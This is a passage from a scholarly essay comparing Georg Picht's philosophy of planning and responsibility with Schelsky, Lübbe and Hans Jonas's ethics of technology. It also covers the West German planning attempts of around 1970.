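Picht partly answers this in his 1967 book. His forecasts are conditional, so planners who follow his definition can't claim certainty, and group interests have a place in the process. But he started from organised groups rather than from the individual, as Dahrendorf did, and giving a builders' association a seat on a committee is different from letting builders go their own way. A planner who takes Dahrendorf seriously would deliberately leave some towns out of the plan, and nothing in Picht's scheme prevents this.

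### Schelsky and Lübbe on utopia

Helmut Schelsky, a conservative sociologist, had criticised Picht's school proposals in 1961. In a 1966 essay on planning the future, he attacked the wider enthusiasm for rational design. He believed that technical constraints already limited the freedom of individuals and politicians, and that the planners were turning this tendency into an ideology. He accused them of thinking too little about what could go wrong, and of treating one utopia, a society constructed to function, as absolute. Other utopias would disappear, he argued, although competition between utopias had always driven social and cultural progress.

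Picht's best defence is that his goal of preserving reason and freedom allows for rival utopias. That defence weakens when he speaks of catastrophe. If survival is at stake, every competing vision seems dispensable, and people who question the emergency look irresponsible. The word "scientific" makes this worse, because it suggests that experts could certify one utopia as correct. Forecasters can show that some futures are impossible, but several will normally remain, and choosing between them is political.

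In 1961 the broadcaster Hessischer Rundfunk invited Picht to debate Schelsky on air. Picht declined, saying that theirs was a scientific controversy they should settle in private and that others should conduct the public argument. Hannig suspects that this was a pretext. Whatever the reason, refusing a public debate was a poor way to keep utopias in competition.

Hermann Lübbe, a philosopher and Social Democrat who once served as a state secretary in Düsseldorf, drew the opposite conclusion from similar worries. In a 1966 essay he conceded that planning inspired by a final goal of history can lead to totalitarian rule, but he argued that planners could do without utopia. He described pragmatic planning as starting from technical details that people already control and extending outwards. In his view, nobody directs progress as a whole, and practical constraints would soon break up any total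 plan.

This is attractive in a democracy because people who disagree about the good society can still agree that a town needs a sewer, and if the sewer is in the wrong place, they can move it without having to question their ideals. Picht's demand that people interpret planning pragmatically shows that he accepted some of this.

Nuclear power is the best evidence for his disagreement with the rest. Ruck describes how elites in different countries came to agree in the 1950s on supplying electricity everywhere, and how West Germany invested early in the programmes that followed. Each reactor could pass for pragmatic planning, but together they served a vision of everlasting growth, which even the student movement hardly questioned. By the early 1970s, the logic of these large projects seemed to rule out any correction from society. The planners did have a utopia, but nobody had been able to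 vote against it because they had never presented it as one. This supports Picht against Lübbe, but it also supports Schelsky's fear of a single utopia and Dahrendorf's fear of plans that nobody can correct.

### What happened when the government tried

The new coalition wanted a reorganised Chancellery to coordinate the tasks of all federal ministries and the states, which would have made it in effect a national planning centre. The attempt failed during 1970 because, according to Ruck, the planners had unrealistic ideas about what the administration could technically do, underestimated how firmly officials would hold on to their structures and routines, and showed too little respect for the independence of ministers and the rights of the states.

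These causes concern how to plan, which Picht had called the biggest problem, and have little to do with bad forecasts or a wrong goal. They also fit his warning about the gap between planners' abilities and their tasks.

The failure does undermine his hopes for rapid central planning. In 1964 he had complained that the country lacked a "planning apparatus", and he thought the states' control of education stood in the way. The states' rights did obstruct the Chancellery, but the number of Abitur holders continued to rise steeply after 1970 without a planning centre there. Where most people want the same thing, a country can apparently make considerable progress with an advisory council, eleven state governments and much improvisation. That doesn't mean the same approach would work for world food supply, where the participants agree on less and have no common government.

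From the early 1970s, a growing number of local citizens' groups opposed large building projects, the clearance of old city districts and the redrawing of municipal boundaries. Ruck thinks planners had hardly noticed such people before, because they were looking at institutions or at society as a whole. Some planners then tried to include them, mainly to protect their projects from disruption. But many protesters rejected the growth that the projects were supposed to serve.

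The protests confirm Picht's view that a plan has to consider the people it affects. They also show a weakness in his account of participation, which brings group interests together while planners are working out what to do. Participation at that stage helps with a dispute over the route of a road, but it comes too late for people who don't want the road because they disagree with the utopia behind it. They need a say in choosing that utopia. The protests against the reactor at Wyhl, on which FEST had to advise, were at least partly of this kind. Better consultation about the site would not have satisfied opponents who doubted that the country needed so much electricity.

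## Picht, Hans Jonas and German technology ethics

In 1979 Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-Jewish philosopher who had long taught in New York, published *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (*The Imperative of Responsibility*), an ethics for technological civilisation. It gave the protesters who doubted that West Germany needed more growth a work of philosophy to appeal to. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, writes that environmentalists made it a standard work, though they read it selectively. Jonas agreed with Picht that technical power makes people responsible for humanity's future, but he wanted them to respond mainly with restraint, whereas Picht wanted them to plan.

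### An ethics for new powers

*Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972) begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that celebrates human skill. In the chorus, people plough the earth year after year, but the earth remains "unwearied". Jonas infers that nature seemed to need no protection, so ethics dealt only with how people treated one another. Later moralists mostly kept to this limit. "Love thy neighbour as thyself" applies to people who are alive now and near enough to meet, and Kant wrote that nobody needs science to know what duty requires.

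Modern technology changed this because its effects spread across the planet, add up and often can't be reversed. A century of driving affects the climate, even though no single car journey makes a noticeable difference. Jonas concluded that people now have a duty to know what their actions will cause. He added that they can't fully meet this duty, because their ability to predict lags behind their ability to act. They must therefore also recognise their ignorance and restrain their power accordingly.

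In his 1979 book, Jonas turned this into a new imperative. People should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life on earth" (quoted in Hoppe 2024, *Das „Prinzip Antworten“*). The word "genuine" means that survival alone is not enough. Kant asked whether a principle could hold as a universal law, while Jonas asks what effects an action will actually have. Jonas also worried about cloning and other techniques people could use to redesign themselves.

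Jonas's guide to action was a "heuristic of fear". He argued that people recognise misery and slavery more easily than they agree on what is good, so they should imagine what they stand to lose. They should give the bad forecast priority over the good one when humanity's existence is at stake, because nobody has the right to gamble with it.

Fear does not explain why humanity ought to continue, so Jonas tried to ground this duty ontologically, in the nature of being itself. In Theis's reconstruction, the argument starts from purposes. A hammer has a purpose only because people make and use it, but a cat lying in wait for a mouse has a purpose of its own, even without a conscious plan. Living nature therefore contains purposes that no human put there. Wherever there is a purpose, some things are good or bad for it, so nature contains values too. Jonas then argues that being is worth more than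 not being, and that human beings have to preserve it because they can take responsibility.

Jonas's step from purposes to duties is weak. Catching a mouse serves the cat's purpose and defeats the mouse's, but neither fact obliges a bystander to do anything. Theis considers the metaphysical grounding the most problematic side of Jonas's ethics. Jonas conceded that a duty towards people who do not yet exist may be impossible to justify without religion.

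### Did one influence the other?

Picht published his main texts on responsibility and planning before Jonas gave his 1972 lecture, but Jonas had been approaching the subject for years.

| Year | Picht | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | | Essay on humans as trustees of a divine cause |
| 1967 | "Der Begriff der Verantwortung"; *Prognose, Utopie, Planung* | |
| 1969 | *Mut zur Utopie*; *Wahrheit, Vernunft, Verantwortung* | Essays on medical experiments and the definition of death |
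| 1972–73 | | "Technology and Responsibility", as a lecture and then in print |
| 1978 | Essay on justification and justice | |
| 1979 | | *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* |
| 1980–81 | *Hier und Jetzt* | |

Picht's priority does not show that Jonas drew on him. Jonas had already written in 1961 that human beings are the mortal trustees of an immortal cause, and a German version was in print by 1963. By the same reasoning, one could just as well derive Picht's language of entrustment from Jonas.

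There is no evidence that either Picht or Jonas cited the other. Theis traces Jonas's path to the book through the 1961 essay, the papers on medicine and biology, and the 1972 lecture, but does not include Picht. Klawitter uses both philosophers but does not connect them.

In a passage that Hoppe quotes, Jonas feels responsible primarily for the thing that has a claim on his action, and only secondarily for his conduct and its consequences. This is strikingly close to Picht's view that whatever is in our care comes before our own acts. But the two men could easily have reached this idea separately, because they had a good deal in common. Heidegger taught Picht, and Nielsen-Sikora (2015), in *Ist das „Prinzip Verantwortung“ noch aktuell?*, lists Heidegger among Jonas's teachers too. Both men argued with Kant, wrote after Hiroshima and knew the biblical idea that people hold the earth in trust.

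### Fear or a designed future

Suppose chemists develop a pesticide that would probably double harvests in poor countries, with a small chance that it would make farmland all over the world permanently sterile. Under Jonas's rule, that small chance is enough to keep the pesticide in the laboratory until the chemists know more. Picht would start by asking what food supply people want in thirty years. He would have forecasters work out whether the world could reach it with the pesticide, and whether it could without. Planners would then settle who must build the stores, breed the plants and pay for them.

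Jonas's rule is useful because people who disagree about the good life can all recognise a ruined planet. It helps less when refusing a technology is also dangerous. If the alternative to the pesticide is mass famine, a government faces two bad forecasts and can't choose between them by fear alone. Picht's method at least requires it to compare whole courses of action. But his method has no special rule for irreversible losses, and a sensible planner would borrow one from Jonas.

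Picht and Jonas also justify the duty differently. Picht appeals to history and leaves open before whom people are responsible, whereas Jonas wanted an argument that would bind believers and unbelievers alike. Picht therefore has less to defend, but he gives an unbeliever little reason to care whether there will be any people in a thousand years, while Jonas tries to give one.

Dieter Birnbacher, whose view Klawitter reports, offers an alternative to both philosophers' groundings. He is a utilitarian who counts benefit and harm equally in every generation, however distant, and regards each additional life as a good if the person finds it worth living on the whole. On his view, the living therefore have some duty to provide for descendants. This argument requires neither faith nor purposes in nature, but it makes the case for humanity's continuation depend on a balance of happiness, whereas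 Jonas thinks there ought to be a humanity in any case.

Picht and Jonas agree more about who must act than their remedies suggest. Jonas wrote that the aggregate matters, not the individual doer, and that morality had to enter technology "in the form of public policy". He also asked what force should represent the future in the present. Picht wanted people to create the missing institutions, above the level of the state if necessary. Restraint also requires such institutions, because a country that gives up a profitable technology on its own may lose the business to its neighbours.

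As Hoppe recalls, in April 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court declared Germany's climate law partly unconstitutional because the constitution requires a proportionate distribution of freedom between generations. A court can thus stop a parliament from using up its successors' options, which is roughly what Jonas wanted, but Picht's approach still requires an authority that can run a grain reserve, which a court can't do.

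### How far the attack on utopia reaches Picht

Jonas attacked utopia in the last chapter of his book. His main opponent was the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch, whose title *Das Prinzip Hoffnung* (*The Principle of Hope*) he echoed in his own. Bloch hoped that socialism and technology together would rebuild the earth, end drudgery and let people become fully human for the first time. Jonas replied that the planet lacks the food, raw materials and energy for general abundance. He doubted that people would flourish with only hobbies to occupy them. He also rejected the idea that everyone who has lived so far was a preliminary stage, arguing that genuine human beings, with all their ambiguity, have always existed.

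Very little of this applies to Picht. Because he tied utopia to forecasts, he had to consider the earth's limits from the start. He aimed to preserve reason and freedom, which presupposes that people already have them, and he promised neither abundance nor a new kind of human being.

Jonas's 1972 argument about ignorance is a more serious challenge. Planners who reorganise the world's food supply are also intervening globally, and the effects of their plan will also add up in ways that nobody can fully foresee. Picht had forecasters begin again after each round of planning, which helps with mistakes that people can correct but not with irreversible ones, such as the extinction of a species. However, Jonas did not always follow his own warning. Hoppe points out that in his 1979 book he writes of a "calculable" real future, and she thinks he overestimates how well people can foresee the consequences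 of their actions.

Picht could also reply that Jonas has a utopia of his own. By "utopia" Picht meant only a picture of a future that action could bring about, and a world in which people have deliberately preserved genuine human life fits that definition. Somebody also has to decide which human life counts as genuine, and Hoppe complains that Jonas leaves this unclear. Picht and Jonas really disagree about how much of the future people should design. Jonas wants to secure the minimum that later generations need to choose for themselves. That is a good rule for reactors and pesticides, but people who are hungry now need their government to do more than avoid making things worse.

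### When responsibility outgrows people

Klenk and Sand (2020), in *Prometheus' Legacy*, criticize the premise, shared by Picht and Jonas, that greater technical power brings greater responsibility. They call it the "Olympian" view, after the gods who punished Prometheus for giving people fire, and name Jonas as probably its most prominent advocate.

Klenk and Sand give the example of a woman who promises to have dinner with old school friends on Saturday, to meet a college friend afterwards, and then to see several more people the same evening. She could keep any one of these promises but not all of them, so at some point she has a duty to stop promising. If every new technology adds to our responsibilities in the same way, and human capacities are limited, we will eventually have a duty to stop developing technology altogether. Klenk and Sand find this conclusion absurd. They consider the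 objection that new technology might help us meet the new responsibilities, but reply that nobody can count on this, so stopping would still be the safest course.

The comparison fails because the woman can stop without harming anyone. If a civilisation of billions stops developing vaccines and crops, people it could have saved will die, and on Picht's account it is responsible for that omission. The philosopher Hans Lenk made a similar point in a 1981 lecture. In *Herausforderung der Ethik durch technologische Macht*, he argued that humanity has come to depend on technical progress and could not free itself without catastrophes. Stopping is therefore also a use of our power, and we would be responsible for it.

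This removes the absurd conclusion, but people may still have more responsibility than they can manage. Lenk suggests dividing it according to power, knowledge and position. The engineers and chemists who monitor a city's water supply have more responsibility for it than the residents do. In a passage that Klawitter quotes, Lenk adds that nobody is responsible for everything alone, although the total responsibility doesn't shrink when people share it. The same rule deals with Klenk and Sand's complaint about fairness, since people whose mobility has not increased in recent decades have no duty to repair the damage that increased mobility has caused. It would also fill a gap in Picht's account, which does not say how to divide the work.

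Klenk and Sand propose to put responsibility before technology. They argue that engineers should begin with a problem such as hunger or disease and ask whether a technical remedy is the right one, since better distribution of education, health care and wealth may achieve more. They do not mention Picht, but he also began with the people in need and could easily have accepted their proposal.

### What technology ethics took from Picht

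The ethics of technology hardly existed as a field in West Germany when Picht wrote. As late as 1981, Lenk complained that the ethical discussion of technology's consequences had barely begun and that philosophers had no worked-out theory of responsibility in science and technology. He counted only one German book from the previous ten years titled *Technik und Verantwortung* ("Technology and Responsibility"), by the industrial chemist Hans Sachsse. He knew of the Göttingen Declaration, but thought that such initiatives had led to criticism of particular projects rather than a broad ethical debate.

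Lenk's bibliography includes Jonas's book but nothing by Picht. Lenk argued for a caretaker's responsibility that looks ahead and prevents harm, which resembles Picht's view. Klawitter quotes him describing the move from the responsibility of those who caused something to that of a trustee, which Lenk presents as Jonas's main idea. There is no sign that he drew on Picht for it.

Klawitter, whose treatise cites works up to 1986, relies more heavily on Picht. He follows him on the history of the word and on the scientist as a judge who does not have to answer to nature. He uses these points from Picht to conclude that modern philosophy lacks the idea of responsibility where it deals with nature. On what the living owe future generations, he relies on Jonas, Lenk and Birnbacher instead. He writes there that everyone shares responsibility for recognising future tasks that are not yet anybody's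 job. This resembles Picht's thinking, but Klawitter names no source for it, so Picht's influence here is only a guess.

Wolfgang Huber is a more obvious candidate for Picht's influence, because he was deputy head of FEST until 1980 and must have known Picht's ideas well. Their accounts of responsibility have a similar structure, but this is weak evidence of influence, since Hoppe treats a three-part relation as the usual definition of the concept. Huber's defence of autonomy also counts against Picht's influence. Their years together at FEST make some influence likely, but they don't show which of Huber's ideas came from Picht.

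Former colleagues did much to keep Picht's philosophy available after his death. In 1985 Constanze Eisenbart edited *Georg Picht – Philosophie der Verantwortung*, a 132-page collection of essays with a contribution by Hellmut Becker, who had co-written the Tübingen Memorandum. Her study edition of Picht's work began the same year, six years after Jonas's book came out.

More recent work on Picht comes largely from outside technology ethics. Hannig studied him as a media intellectual, and lesson plans for religious education apply his concept of responsibility to the Scholl siblings' resistance to the Nazis. Hoppe wants to renew the ethics of responsibility by taking the "answer" in *Verantwortung* seriously. She names Karl-Otto Apel, Dietrich Böhler and Bernhard Waldenfels as philosophers who have brought out this connection, but omits Picht, who also belongs on the list.

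Jonas had some practical advantages over Picht. He put his theory into a single book with a quotable imperative, while readers had to assemble Picht's from essays, lectures and reports. The book sold about 200,000 copies in Germany, and Chancellor Helmut Schmidt named it as his holiday reading. Theis attributes its success to growing awareness of ecological and nuclear danger. Picht had issued his warnings a decade too early to benefit from that awareness.

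The difference between their remedies probably mattered as much as the timing. By 1979 the Chancellery's attempt at central planning had failed, and many citizens' groups knew planners as the people who wanted to put a road or a reactor next to their homes. These groups could use Jonas's arguments to demand that a government stop such projects, whereas Picht would have asked them to trust it with a larger plan.
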